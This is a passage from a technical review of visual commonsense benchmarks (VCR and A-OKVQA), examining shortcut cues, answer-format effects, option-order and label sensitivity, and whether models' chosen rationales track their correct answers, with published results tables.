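Some of those words clearly mattered. In one example, the question is what two people are feeling. The right answer is that they are both happy, and one distractor is that they don't like the restaurant. When the edit blanked out "restaurant", R2C switched to that distractor. Ye and Kovashka take this as a sign that R2C relied too heavily on the mismatch between the image and a restaurant. But checking whether the picture shows a restaurant is a proper use of it, and a person would also find "they do not like the ___" harder to reject. The test is good evidence that one or two words can decide a model's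 choice, but weaker evidence that those words are trivial.

R2C scored 65.9% on three-word answers, slightly above its 63.8% on full ones. The procedure chose the three words using the labels that mark each option as right or wrong, so this result, which looks like the most damaging in the study, deserves much less weight. The procedure kept the words that made the right option look most right and the distractors look most wrong. For the store question, that could mean keeping "carriage" and dropping everything that made the carriage sound plausible.

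B2T2's accuracy rose from 68.5% on full answers to 80.4% on five words selected with the labels' help. Part of an answer can't contain more information than the whole, so the gain must come from the selection. R2C's result therefore shows that a model can choose between well-picked fragments, but not that R2C ignores the rest of an ordinary answer or could find the three useful words by itself. On rationales, three words were not nearly enough, even with the labels' help.

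### Replacing the tags at random

VCR's tags are supposed to connect the text to particular people in the picture. To test whether models use this connection, Li and colleagues replaced each tag with another chosen at random, so that the text pointed to the wrong region. In a separate test, they removed the tags.

| Model | Answers: normal | Random tags | No tags | Joint score: normal | Random tags | No tags |
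|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNITER | 74.4% | 73.5% | 68.6% | 57.5% | 56.4% | 50.5% |
| VL-BERT | 72.6% | 72.5% | 65.7% | 54.0% | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| VILLA | 75.4% | 74.5% | 69.7% | 59.5% | 58.5% | 52.5% |

Replacing the tags at random lowered the models' answer, rationale and joint scores by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. Removing the tags lowered them by 4 to 8 points, which Li and colleagues attribute to the sentences then lacking subjects. So the scores depended on having a word in the subject's place, but hardly on whether that word pointed to the right person.

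The way VCR is usually fed to a transformer helps explain this. Most models turn a tag such as [person1] into an ordinary word like "person" or a neutral name, and ignore its link to the image region. Swapping one person's tag for another's may therefore barely change the text. Li and colleagues also measured attention from each tag to its region and found it weak in all three models. They compare the values with a maximum of 1.0, which is too strict. One of their two measures is the average of 1 divided by the correct region's rank, and a random order would score roughly 0.24 to 0.46 on images with 5 to 13 objects.

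The replacement test is more convincing, though Li and colleagues don't make clear whether they retrained the models on the altered tags. If they did, the small losses show that models can learn VCR almost as well without knowing who is who. If they didn't, the losses show that models trained on the correct tags barely used them. Either result weakens the claim that these models infer the intentions of a specific person in the picture.

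The distractors are part of the reason. They come from questions about other films, so they tend to describe different events rather than the same event with the people swapped. In the diner example, a model can choose the answer about the pancakes without knowing which man is pointing. If another option had [person1] telling the server about [person4]'s order, the model would need to know who is pointing.

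### A lost clue or unfamiliar text?

A model may do worse on edited questions simply because any edit makes them differ from the training questions. Ye and Kovashka raise this objection. They answer that a method that only adapts to the edited text should improve results on edited questions and worsen them on the originals, while a method that reduces reliance on shortcuts should improve both.

They tested this by training B2T2 in several ways. Two versions trained on options edited by the same procedures as the tests. Others trained on answers with words blanked out at random, at a fixed rate. Their own method begins with many blanks and gradually reduces them:

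blanking rate = initial rate × e^(−decay × training steps)

In the best version, the blanking rate starts at 30% and falls to about 2.5% by the end of the 50,000 training steps. Heavy blanking early on is meant to force the model to use the whole answer, and the later reduction is meant to leave answers nearly complete, like those in the test. The table gives answer scores.

| Training | Original questions | Edited, one person | Edited, groups | One word blanked |
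|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.5% | 63.3% | 65.3% | 37.0% |
| Options edited by rule | 67.0% | 78.8% | 69.9% | 31.6% |
| Options with the worst word blanked | 64.4% | 57.3% | 57.0% | 81.4% |
| 5% of words blanked at random | 69.3% | 63.9% | 66.0% | 48.8% |
| 30% blanked at random | 64.1% | 56.6% | 56.8% | 47.5% |
| 30% blanked at first, then fewer | 69.9% | 65.9% | 66.8% | 54.5% |

The results match their prediction. Training on rule-edited options raised the single-person score to 78.8% but lowered the score on the original questions. Gradually reduced blanking improved all four scores. It also raised the rationale score on the originals from 68.5% to 70.6%.

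This answers only part of the objection. The 78.8% is about 13 points higher than any of these versions of B2T2 scored on the edited single-person questions without such training, probably because the edit introduces a new clue. The right option now tends to have a pronoun, while the distractors tend to have a tag. Ye and Kovashka acknowledge that their edits may add shortcuts, and they advise against training on the edited questions. The ordinary model's score therefore drops both because it loses the old clue and because the reversed clue misleads it.

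The score on the one-word test also improved partly because the model had trained with blanks. Randomly blanking just 5% of words in training raised that score by almost 12 points, but raised the score on the original questions by less than one. The damaging words were chosen using a particular B2T2 model, so they may also do less harm to a model trained with blanks.

Masking words during training helps modestly. Gradual masking added 1.4 points on the original questions and 2.6 on the edited single-person ones, so most of the loss from the edit remained. When Wang and colleagues masked words in the answers while training VL-BERT, a stronger model, its accuracy on the standard questions rose from 75.51% to 75.89%. Their own method, which trains on newly generated options and altered images, raised it to 77.33%. It also raised VL-BERT's score on questions with swapped tags and pronouns from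 71.13% to 74.26%.

They criticise Ye and Kovashka for looking only at exact matches between references to people, and not at other words, the image or the way the distractors were chosen. The criticism is fair, because word counting still works well after the edit. But the narrowness of the edit also makes a fall in score easier to explain, since it has few possible causes.

### The shortcut-mitigated test of 2022

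Wang, Codella and colleagues (2022) reused Ye and Kovashka's edit under the name "Shortcut Mitigated" in *Multimodal Adaptive Distillation for Leveraging Unimodal Encoders for Vision-Language Tasks*. They tested VL-BERT, UNITER and VILLA on the answer questions and varied how many VCR questions the models trained on.

| VCR training | Model | Original | Edited | Above-chance accuracy kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
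| 700 questions | VL-BERT | 30.9% | 26.4% | 23% |
| 700 questions | UNITER | 31.4% | 28.4% | 53% |
| 700 questions | VILLA | 34.8% | 29.4% | 45% |
| 7,000 questions | VL-BERT | 53.5% | 49.3% | 85% |
| 7,000 questions | UNITER | 54.2% | 52.7% | 95% |
| 7,000 questions | VILLA | 57.0% | 54.2% | 91% |
| Full training set | VL-BERT | 75.5% | 71.1% | 91% |
| Full training set | UNITER | 76.7% | 73.8% | 95% |
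| Full training set | VILLA | 78.3% | 75.4% | 95% |

With full training, the newer models lost between 2.8 and 4.4 points. The older models lost 5 points, but that figure covers only questions about one person. Averaged over the whole validation set, with the unedited questions counted as unchanged, their loss on answers would be about 3.6 points. If the 2022 test used the whole set, the newer models were hardly more robust.

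The rows for 700 questions are more revealing. After so little training the models were only 6 to 10 points above chance, and the edit wiped out roughly half of that or more. Tag matching seems to be among the first things a model learns from VCR. With more training it learns other things, and the tags come to account for a smaller part of its score. (The scores for 700 and 7,000 questions are averages over at least four runs, but differences of a point or two could still be noise.)

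The same study's main table lists CLIP, without any VCR training, at 54.8% on the original questions and 58.3% on the edited ones. These figures come from different set-ups, according to the supplement, so the gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the edit. When CLIP compared the image with the answer alone, it scored 54.8% before the edit and 53.8% after. When it compared the image with the question and answer together, its score rose from 50.3% to 58.3%. That 8-point rise is odd, but one possible explanation is that a sentence with "he" in it resembles the captions CLIP learned from more than a sentence with a tag does, which would favour the right option after the edit.

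### Rewording and current models

The main results on rewording VCR's options come from models from 2018 to 2020, all trained on VCR's questions, so they can't be applied directly to today's general models. A model without that training has had less opportunity to learn that the right option tends to repeat the question's tags. It may still choose an option that mentions a dress when the question does, because that option sounds more relevant.

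*MMCOMET* reports that supplying Qwen3-VL and InternVL3 with relevant commonsense knowledge raised their VCR accuracy by 0.3 to 1.5 points. Swapping tags and pronouns changed the older models' scores by more than that, so it would be worth checking whether gains of this size remain when the options are reworded.

Tests on other benchmarks give some idea of how stable newer models are, although they mostly reword the question, not the options. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering* (2025), for instance, a language model rephrases each question or translates it into 11 other languages.

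Simple rephrasing often has little effect on a model's answers. *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness* (2026) compared eight ways of asking about an object's colour, such as "What color is this?" and "Identify the color". On average, three models, including InternVL2, gave the same answer as they did to the basic wording 94% of the time. Qwen2-VL-72B's answers were consistent 93% of the time, but InternVL-26B's only 80%. This is an easy test of stability because the questions ask for plain recognition and the wordings are very close. VCR's options are longer, so rewording them could affect answers more.

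Accuracy can also stay steady while many individual answers change. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) reworded questions about medical tissue images for four systems and found no detectable change in accuracy. Yet between 8% and 23% of answers changed, with new mistakes and new correct answers roughly cancelling out. On VCR, too, far more than 5% of answers could have changed even though the net loss was 5 points, and Ye and Kovashka's totals would not show it.

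Models like CLIP choose the option closest to the image, so their answers depend only on the image and the wording of the options. In *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026) give an example in which CLIP classifies a picture of a dog correctly with the caption template "a photo of a" but wrongly with "photograph of the". Such models can lose more than 6% of their accuracy this way. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues trace the problem partly to a gap between images and texts in the shared vector space, and reduce it by moving one set towards the other. CLIP's multiple-choice score on A-OKVQA could also be sensitive to rewording, since the benchmark's options are only a word or two long and often have synonyms, such as "taxi" for "cab".

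Reversing a question disrupts models' answers much more than rephrasing it does. *Describe, Don't Decide* (2026) used 670 questions about whether two things have the same colour or material, and asked each one again with "different" in place of "same". The two answers contradicted each other 31.4% of the time, and both were right 53.0% of the time. When the models described the two things without seeing the question, and a fixed rule compared the descriptions, contradictions fell to 3.4% and both answers were right 82.8% of the time. The models could evidently see enough to answer many of the questions they got wrong, but the form of the question interfered.

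## How the answer format changes the score

Every A-OKVQA question comes in a multiple-choice and a direct-answer format, so researchers can compare a model's scores on the two. A model that can infer the answer without the options should do about as well in both formats, apart from lucky guesses. If a model scores much lower on direct answers, either the options were helping it or the direct-answer scoring marks good answers wrong.

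### Scoring a direct answer

The formula given earlier, min(n/3, 1), is a simplified version of the VQA scoring that Schwenk and colleagues use. The full version leaves out each of the ten people's answers in turn, applies the formula to the other nine, and averages the ten results. This makes model scores comparable with human scores, since a person's answer can only be compared with the nine others.

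For example, two of the ten people answered "cab" to the question about the man standing by some bags. Eight of the ten groups of nine include both of them, so "cab" earns 2/3. The other two groups include only one of them, so it earns 1/3. The average is

(8 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6

The simpler formula gives 0.67.

| People who gave the answer | Simple formula | Averaged over groups of nine |
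|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 4 or more | 1 | 1 |

With averaging, an answer needs to match those of at least four people, rather than three, to get full marks. Questions like the cab one make a direct-answer score of 100% impossible for any model.

### The same models in both formats

The table gives validation scores. The last column corrects the multiple-choice scores for chance.

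| Model | How it picks an option | Direct answer | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPV-2 | ranks the options by probability | 48.6% | 60.3% | 47% |
| KRISP | nearest to its own answer | 33.7% | 51.9% | 36% |
| LXMERT | nearest to its own answer | 30.7% | 51.4% | 35% |
| ViLBERT | nearest to its own answer | 30.6% | 49.1% | 32% |
| GPT-3, text only | nearest to its own answer | 13.0% | 35.1% | 13% |
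| ClipCap | reads the options, then nearest to its own answer | 30.9% | 56.9% | 43% |
| CLIP, image only | nearest to the photograph | 2.2% | 56.3% | 42% |

Guessing is enough to explain GPV-2's higher score in multiple choice. If it got 48.6% of the questions right and guessed at random among the four options on the rest, it would score 48.6 + 51.4/4, or 61.5%, close to its actual 60.3%. The same calculation predicts 48.2% for ClipCap, almost nine points too low, and 26.7% for CLIP, less than half its actual score.

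CLIP picks the answer that best matches the photograph, from a list of 10,424 in the direct-answer format and from four options in multiple choice. In the direct-answer format, "horse" has to match better than "grass", "fence" and thousands of other words that may also describe the photograph, while in multiple choice it only has to beat "llama", "donkey" and "sheep". Those options also indicate that the question is about an animal, information CLIP otherwise lacks because it wasn't given the question in this test.

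For multiple choice, Schwenk and colleagues put the options in ClipCap's prompt. This probably raises its score by letting it rule out options that don't fit the photograph before it writes an answer. But when they gave GPT-3 the options, its multiple-choice score fell.

The other models in the table, apart from GPV-2 and CLIP, write or select an answer without seeing the options, and a nearest-choice rule then converts it into one of them. The rule represents each word as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, averages the lists for each phrase, and picks the option most similar to the model's answer. It will probably match "taxi" to "cab", as it should, but it may also turn a vague answer into a correct one. A model that writes "legs" when asked what the man on the cart has trouble doing could be credited with "walking". Even an irrelevant answer is matched to one of the options,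 which has the same effect as guessing.

The rule seems to have turned few wrong answers into correct ones beyond what guessing would give. KRISP, LXMERT and ViLBERT score only two to five points higher on multiple choice, after correcting for guessing, than on direct answers. The models with large gaps are ClipCap and CLIP, which use the options themselves.

### Right answers in the wrong words

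Direct-answer scoring can also make a model look worse than it is. It requires an exact match, so a correct answer scores zero if none of the ten people worded it the same way. On 31% of the test questions, none of six models that Schwenk and colleagues compared gave any of the ten human answers. Some of those replies may have been reasonable, but exact matching can't identify them.

Schwenk and colleagues tested a version of ViLBERT trained on VQAv2, apparently without any A-OKVQA training. It scored 42.1% on the multiple-choice test questions, slightly above the 41.5% of the version trained on A-OKVQA, but only 12.0% on direct answers, against 25.9%. Training on A-OKVQA therefore more than doubled the direct-answer score without improving the multiple-choice score. Much of what the model learned from A-OKVQA may have been the style and vocabulary of people's answers.

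General models have the same problem on VQAv2, which uses the same kind of scoring. *Building and better understanding vision-language models* (2024) notes that GPT-4V scored 77.2 on VQAv2, while moondream2, a model with only 1.9 billion parameters whose training included some VQAv2 questions, scored 79.4. In *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025), Zhang, Su and colleagues asked 12 models to answer VQAv2 questions in short phrases where possible. GPT-4o scored 32% with the official scoring program and 88% after people reviewed the answers that hadn't received full marks.

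That is an extreme case, and A-OKVQA's short answers may cause less trouble for models that keep to one or two words. But if a general model wasn't trained on the benchmark, a low direct-answer score could come from poor inference or from a habit of writing full sentences.

### Common and rare answers

Like ViLBERT and GPV-2, the other models that Schwenk and colleagues compared do better on questions with common answers. The table groups the test questions by how many times people gave the correct answer in the training set.

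| Model | 1–5 times | 6–10 | 11–20 | 51–100 | Over 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViLBERT | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 20.0% | 35.9% |
| LXMERT | 0% | 0% | 4.3% | 20.2% | 34.3% |
| KRISP | 0% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 21.8% | 35.2% |
| ClipCap | 4.7% | 4.2% | 9.1% | 25.9% | 34.0% |
| GPT-3 with generated rationales | 8.2% | 9.3% | 9.4% | 18.3% | 24.7% |

LXMERT and KRISP choose from the same kind of fixed list as ViLBERT. An answer that appeared six times should be on that list, so the list can't be the only reason for the three models' zeros. Even an answer that appears ten times may come from a single training question, because each question has ten human answers.

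GPT-3 received only ten solved examples, plus an explanation that a version of ClipCap wrote for each photograph. Its scores vary the least with how common the answer is, as one would expect if training on the benchmark favours common answers. But it still scores three times as high on the most common answers as on the rarest. One reason may be that people agree less about questions with rare answers, which lowers the highest possible score.

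Multiple choice hides part of this weakness because a model can get credit for an answer it cannot give in the direct-answer format. For example, a model whose answer list lacks the word "umami" can still end up with that option if it selects a similar word.

### Free answers from newer models

Rosenthal, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable*, repeated the comparison on A-OKVQA's validation questions with seven general models that had no solved examples to learn from. For the free answers, they removed the options and let each model write up to 256 tokens (words or parts of words). They scored these replies against the correct option rather than the ten human answers. A language model turned the correct option into a sentence, people checked the sentence, and the same language model judged whether each reply agreed with it.

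| Model | Free answer | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 51.2% | 80.5% | 74% |
| Qwen2-VL | 42.0% | 82.0% | 76% |
| Phi-3.5 | 34.5% | 79.4% | 73% |
| LLaVA-OV | 33.5% | 81.3% | 75% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 33.2% | 67.1% | 56% |
| Gemma-3 | 32.0% | 78.0% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 30.3% | 86.8% | 82% |

Guessing explains very little of the difference here. Even after correcting for it, multiple-choice scores are 23 to 52 points higher than free-answer scores. The model that does best in multiple choice does worst at free answers. Kendall's τ between the two rankings is only 0.09, where 1 means they agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated.

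The rankings are less reliable than the gap. Five of the free-answer scores lie between 30% and 35%, each with a margin of error of almost three points, so the order of those five models is mostly due to chance.

The gap is probably too large as well. With a single reference answer, the judge may reject good alternatives, and there can be many, as the cab question shows. The prompt also told models to answer "based solely on the image", which is odd for a test of what the image doesn't directly show. This may have led careful models to answer that they couldn't tell. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that they did not systematically check the judge's decisions.

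Each model also received its own free answer before choosing an option. With the options labeled by capital letters, Qwen2.5-VL chose correctly 87.7% of the time when the prompt included its earlier answer and 87.6% when it didn't. If most of the free answers had been wrong, they would probably have misled the model at least occasionally. Either the options let the model correct itself, or many of the answers marked wrong were close to right.

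Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026) separate these possibilities better in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, a study of video benchmarks. They had Gemini 3.6 Flash answer questions with and without options. On EgoSchema, a set of questions about videos filmed from the camera wearer's point of view, it scored 80.6% in multiple choice. When it answered without options, one language model judging the answers accepted only 22.6% of them, and another accepted 30.2%. But when a language model matched each free answer to the closest option, the score was 73.9%. Most of the gap therefore came from strict scoring, though matching, like the nearest-choice rule, can also mark a vague answer correct.

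Piercy and colleagues also tested agents, which search a video in several steps before answering. One agent scored 85.5% on the benchmark NExT-QA whether it had the options from the start or received them only for the final choice. On LVBench, which uses long videos, withholding the options until the end lowered its score by three points. For this agent, the options mostly helped with choosing an answer and did little to guide the search. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on A-OKVQA, where a model would write down what it infers from the photograph before seeing the options.

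Using a language model as the judge adds some uncertainty. Zhang, Su and colleagues scored the same replies to another benchmark with two versions of GPT-4o, and one version consistently gave scores 6% higher, though the ranking of the tested models didn't change. In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (2026), two judges agreed on 96.6% of replies, and multiple-choice scores were still 25 to 60 points above free-answer scores. Disagreement between judges is therefore unlikely to explain gaps as large as those on A-OKVQA, although two judges can share the same bias.

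VCR has no direct-answer format, but some researchers have turned it into a writing task. In *Generative Visual Commonsense Answering and Explaining with Generative Scene Graph Constructing*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write both the answer and the explanation. In one example, the question is what three people are doing, and the reference answer is that they are eating and drinking together. One version of the model wrote that they were having a conversation, which is also plausible for people at a dinner table. Automatic measures can't determine whether such an answer is correct. The full model scored 13.3 on BLEU-4, which counts shared four-word sequences, and 91.1 on BERTScore, which compares meanings. Neither score measures accuracy, so they don't show how much VCR accuracy would drop without answer options.

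### Shuffling and relabelling the options

The order of the options shouldn't affect whether a model answers correctly. Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, tested whether it does on A-OKVQA's validation questions. They counted a question as correct only if the model chose the right answer in all 24 possible orders of the four options.

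| Model | Original order | Right in every order |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B | 83.3% | 47.3% |
| Emu2-Chat | 81.9% | 63.7% |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 77.9% | 55.4% |
| LLaVA-7B | 52.9% | 0.1% |

This test is very strict. A model that was right 97% of the time, with independent mistakes, would get all 24 orders right on only 48% of questions. That calculation is only a rough guide because real mistakes cluster on the harder questions, but it shows why the second column should be read as the share of questions the model answers correctly in every order, not as ordinary accuracy. For LLaVA-v1.5-13B, that share is a little under half.

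Average accuracy changes much less. In *VMMU* (2025), a Vietnamese benchmark, shuffling the options once changed scores by about a third of a point and left the ranking of models unchanged. As with rewording, many answers can change while the total stays steady. Some models favour certain positions. *Order Matters* (2024) found the highest accuracy on MMBench when the right option came last.

The labels can matter even more than the order of the options. Rosenthal and colleagues tried 48 layouts, which varied the labels (A, a, 1 or I), the punctuation around them and the separators between options. They also rotated the options so that position wouldn't affect the results. On A-OKVQA, LLaVA-OV scored from 3.8% to 91.1% depending on the layout, while Gemma-3 stayed between 77% and 79%.

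A score of 3.8% is far below chance, so it can't simply reflect a lack of common sense. The cause seems to be how some models split text into tokens. They merge the bracket and letter in "(a)" into one token, so the prompt never contains the plain "a" token that the model has to return. The scoring also accepts only the exact label, so "a)" counts as wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues list lowercase letters in brackets as A-OKVQA's standard layout. Switching to a layout that had worked well on another benchmark raised LLaVA-OV's score by 48 points and LLaVA-1.5's by 65.

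The layout also affects larger and newer models, but less. On V*Bench, a test of small visual details, GPT-5.2-mini's accuracy ranged from 67.6% to 71.8% depending on the layout. That 4.2-point difference is larger than many of the gaps between recent models on A-OKVQA.

### "None of the above" and harder distractors

A model can pick the right option by rejecting the other three, without being sure that the option is right. Replacing the correct option with "none of the above" is one way to check for this. If the model had inferred that the man on the cart has trouble walking, it should reject the remaining options of riding, breathing and magic, but if it only looks for the least bad option, it would probably choose one of them.

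*Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) reports this test on photographs of birds and dogs. When the options left out the species or breed shown, Qwen2.5-VL-7B correctly chose "none of the above" only 3% to 4% of the time. InternVL2.5-8B did so 18% of the time on birds and 34% on dogs. The questions are difficult, so the models may have been unable to identify the animals even with the correct name among the options.

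Text-only models also struggle when the correct answer is "none of the above." In *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024), only GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini ever got more than 48.5% of these questions right. Some of the tests began with solved examples in which "none of the above" was correct, so unfamiliarity with that answer can't fully explain the low scores. Running this test on A-OKVQA would show how many correct choices depend on elimination.

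Another approach keeps the right answer and makes the distractors harder. Zhang, Su and colleagues used several copies of GPT-4o to generate distractors based on likely mistakes, such as misreading the image or reasoning badly. Other copies criticise these distractors, select the hardest and check that only one option is correct. Their benchmark includes A-OKVQA questions, but they compared old and new distractors only on three other datasets. On one of these, MMMU, which draws on exams and textbooks, four models averaged 41.8% with the human distractors and 40.7% with the new ones. A-OKVQA's distractors may have more room for improvement, because CLIP does well on them without seeing the question.

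Chen, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Correction*, had GPT-4 write new VCR distractors from scene descriptions, and people then screened the distractors. In one still, two people are moving a boat into the ocean to escape. The original distractors were that they were having a playdate, observing a test and racing go-karts, and a model can reject all three by recognising a boat. The new ones are that they are playing tug-of-war with the boat, pulling it out of the water and setting up a display on the beach. To reject these, a model has to work out which way the boat is going and why.

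Chen and colleagues made the distractors to test whether models can explain what is wrong with them, not to measure how far VCR accuracy falls. Measuring that drop would require a human score, because a single still may not show whether two people are pushing a boat into the water or pulling it out. It would also require an options-only test, because GPT-4 wrote the new wrong answers and people wrote the right ones, and Adversarial Matching was meant to avoid that mix.

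## Whether right answers come with right reasons

Zellers and colleagues wanted models to answer correctly "for the right reasons", so they gave VCR a second round in which the model chooses a rationale. The survey by Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj likens this round to showing your work in an exam. A student's working is informative because the same student wrote the answer and usually reached it through that working. In VCR, the model that chooses the rationale may not be the one that chose the answer, and the rationale need not have led to the answer.

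### Right rationales after wrong answers

If the rationale round caught answers that a model had reached by luck or by a shortcut, the model should choose the right rationale much more often after a right answer than after a wrong one. The published scores are enough to check this. On VCR's validation questions, UNITER got 74.4% of answers and 76.9% of rationales right, and both right on 57.5% of questions. Its success on rationales was therefore

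after a right answer: 57.5 / 74.4 = 77%

after a wrong answer: (76.9 − 57.5) / (100 − 74.4) = 19.4 / 25.6 = 76%

The two rates are almost the same, so the joint score is almost the product of the two separate scores, 0.744 × 0.769 = 57.2%. With those separate scores, the joint score could have been anywhere from 51.3% to 74.4%.

The same calculation gives similar results for other models. The scores for VL-BERT, UNITER and VILLA are for validation questions, and the rest are for test questions.

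| Model | Q→A × QA→R | Q→AR reported | Right rationale after right answer | After wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 43.8% | 44.0% | 68% | 67% |
| VL-BERT | 53.7% | 54.0% | 74% | 73% |
| UNITER | 57.2% | 57.5% | 77% | 76% |
| VILLA | 59.3% | 59.5% | 79% | 78% |
| GPT-4, four examples | 55.4% | 56.2% | 76% | 72% |
| GPT4RoI | 81.4% | 81.6% | 91% | 89% |
| OV-Grounding | 84.8% | 85.0% | 93% | 91% |

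In a 2023 study by Li and colleagues, three vision-language transformers chose the right rationale about three quarters of the time, whether or not they had answered the question correctly.

GPT-4 has the largest gap, at four points, possibly because the same general model handled both rounds. But even a small correlation between the rounds need not come from shared reasoning, because a dark still or a badly worded question makes both choices harder.

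On the *Visual Commonsense Reasoning* leaderboard, an ensemble called Visual-Lang-base got 74.1% of the rationales right but only 17.7% of the answers, which shows how separate the two rounds can be. The answer score is worse than guessing and probably reflects a mistake in the submission.

### Why the first answer hardly matters

The main cause is that the second round supplies the correct answer. Suppose a model answers that the man in the diner is pointing because he has just told a joke. It then receives the correct answer, about the pancakes, and chooses a reason for that, so its mistake doesn't carry over. None of the four rationales would support the joke answer anyway, because Adversarial Matching picked them to suit the correct one.

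Models also rely mostly on the supplied answer in the second round. Li, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Answering and Explanation for Visual Commonsense Reasoning*, removed the question but kept the correct answer. R2C's rationale score fell only from 67.2% to 66.3%, and the scores of two similar models, HGL and CCN, fell by less than a point. The researchers attribute this to words and tags that the right answer and the right rationale share. That is probably part of the reason, but VCR's answers are full sentences that often make the question easy to guess, so removing the question may take away little information.

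The two rounds also often use separate models. Zellers and colleagues give an example in which R2C correctly predicts that [person2] will say how cute [person4]'s children are. For the rationale, it gives 60% to an option about [person4] facing a crib and 31% to the right one, that [person4] seems to be showing [person2] a photo. A different model had chosen the answer, so the mistake about the crib is no evidence of how that model reached it, though Zellers and colleagues treat the example as evidence of what R2C understands about the scene.

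Using one model for both rounds doesn't solve the problem. When Li and colleagues tried this in 2023, the model still received the correct answer in the second round. Accuracy rose slightly, which they suspect was because the shared model had twice as much training data.

The human scores seem to follow the same pattern, since 0.91 × 0.93 is 84.6% and the reported joint score is 85.0%. But different workers chose the answers and the rationales. The first group got 18 of the 200 questions wrong, and the second group picked the right rationale for 16 of those. These scores can't show whether people who answer correctly do so for the right reasons. Testing that would require the same people to answer and then justify their own answers.

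### Rationales that reveal the answer

The leaderboard requires models to answer before seeing the rationales because the rationales can reveal the answer. Even wrong rationales can reveal it, since Adversarial Matching chose them for their relevance to the question and correct answer. In the diner example, one wrong rationale mentions pancakes, so a model that read it first could pick the answer about ordering pancakes without looking at the still. The leaderboard can't fully enforce this rule because the submitted predictions don't show how a model produced its answers.

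An experiment in *A Multi-Modal Context Reasoning Approach for Conditional Inference* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) shows how much a rationale can reveal about the answer. The researchers trained models to choose the answer when given the question and the right rationale, a task called QR→A, and tested them on VCR's 26,534 validation questions.

| Model | Uses the image | QR→A accuracy |
|---|---|---|
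| MVPTR | yes | 85.3% |
| Oscar | yes | 86.0% |
| OFA-large | yes | 89.4% |
| CALeC | yes | 90.5% |
| RoBERTa-large | no | 91.8% |
| ModCR | yes | 94.0% |

RoBERTa-large, a text-only model, beat four models that also had the film stills. The researchers' own model, ModCR, adds visual information to RoBERTa-large and scored only about two points higher. The researchers conclude that the other vision-language models reason poorly from text. That may be true, but the result also means that the question and rationale nearly determine the answer, so the still adds little.

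The 2022 paper by Li, Guo and colleagues supports this. They trained versions of R2C, CCN and TAB-VCR on the same task with the stills, which scored between 92.6% and 93.1%. The original models score between 63.8% and 69.9% on the ordinary answer task, so providing the rationale almost eliminates the differences between them.

These scores don't mean that the rationales are bad, because a good reason should support its conclusion. A rationale saying that the server is bringing food also describes part of the picture, while others may simply repeat the answer's tags or words. QR→A accuracy doesn't distinguish between these two kinds. Either way, an answer chosen with the rationale in view is not evidence of visual common sense, so anyone testing a general model on VCR should avoid putting the answers and rationales in one prompt.

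### Training the two rounds together

Li, Guo and colleagues used QR→A, the task of choosing an answer with the right rationale in view, to connect VCR's answering and rationale rounds. Their method, ARC (Answering and Reasoning Coupling), first trains a "teacher" model on this task. The answer model then learns to choose correctly and to match the teacher's probabilities for the four answers. The rationale model learns to make its internal representation of the right rationale resemble the teacher's. The teacher is not used in the final test, so the answer model receives no rationale there.

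| Model | Q→AR before | Q→AR with ARC | With ARC: right rationale after right answer | After wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2C | 43.1% | 45.9% | 69% | 69% |
| CCN | 45.5% | 49.3% | 71% | 70% |
| TAB-VCR | 50.6% | 51.8% | 73% | 72% |
| VL-BERT | 54.0% | 54.5% | 75% | 74% |
| UNITER | 57.5% | 57.7% | 77% | 76% |

All five joint scores rose, but the last two columns, calculated from the published scores, are still nearly equal. ARC made the models somewhat better at each round without making a right rationale depend on a right answer. The stronger models gained very little. CCN's large gain is partly doubtful, because the paper lists CCN's original rationale score as 68.3% in one place and 70.5% in another. If the higher figure is correct, ARC improved that score by only 0.6 points.

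The leaderboard has a similar comparison from a team at Shandong University, where several of ARC's developers worked. Its entries named UNITER_independent, UNITER_joint and UNITER_kd have joint scores of 58.6%, 58.8% and 59.0%. ("kd" probably stands for knowledge distillation, the kind of teacher-student training that ARC uses.)

ARC also raised R2C's joint score from 29.3% to 32.6% on questions in which Li, Guo and colleagues had replaced verbs and nouns with synonyms. Both scores are far below R2C's 43.1% on the original wording. But the online tool they used sometimes damaged the sentences, for example by turning "He's about to start singing" into "He's around to begin singing", and this accounts for part of the drop.

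Asking the model to explain its own answer, right or wrong, would test the link between answer and reason more directly. Yuan and colleagues point out that most earlier work treats both choosing an answer and choosing a reason as classification, which limits its use in more general settings. Having the model write its reason would avoid the ready-made options, but somebody would have to judge whether the reason is good.

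### Giving a model the reasons on A-OKVQA

A-OKVQA doesn't score rationales, but Schwenk and colleagues used its human-written ones to examine what models lack. They tested GPV-2 with one rationale added to the question. Since some rationales contain the answer, they also ran a version that replaced the answer word with a placeholder.

| GPV-2's extra text | Multiple choice: validation | Test | Direct answer: validation | Test |
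|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3% | 53.7% | 48.6% | 40.7% |
| Rationale, answer hidden | 65.1% | 58.3% | 52.7% | 43.9% |
| Full rationale | 73.4% | 67.2% | 58.9% | 51.7% |

On the multiple-choice validation questions, the full rationale added 13.1 points, but only 4.8 when the answer word was hidden. So well over half of the gain depended on the rationale containing the answer word.

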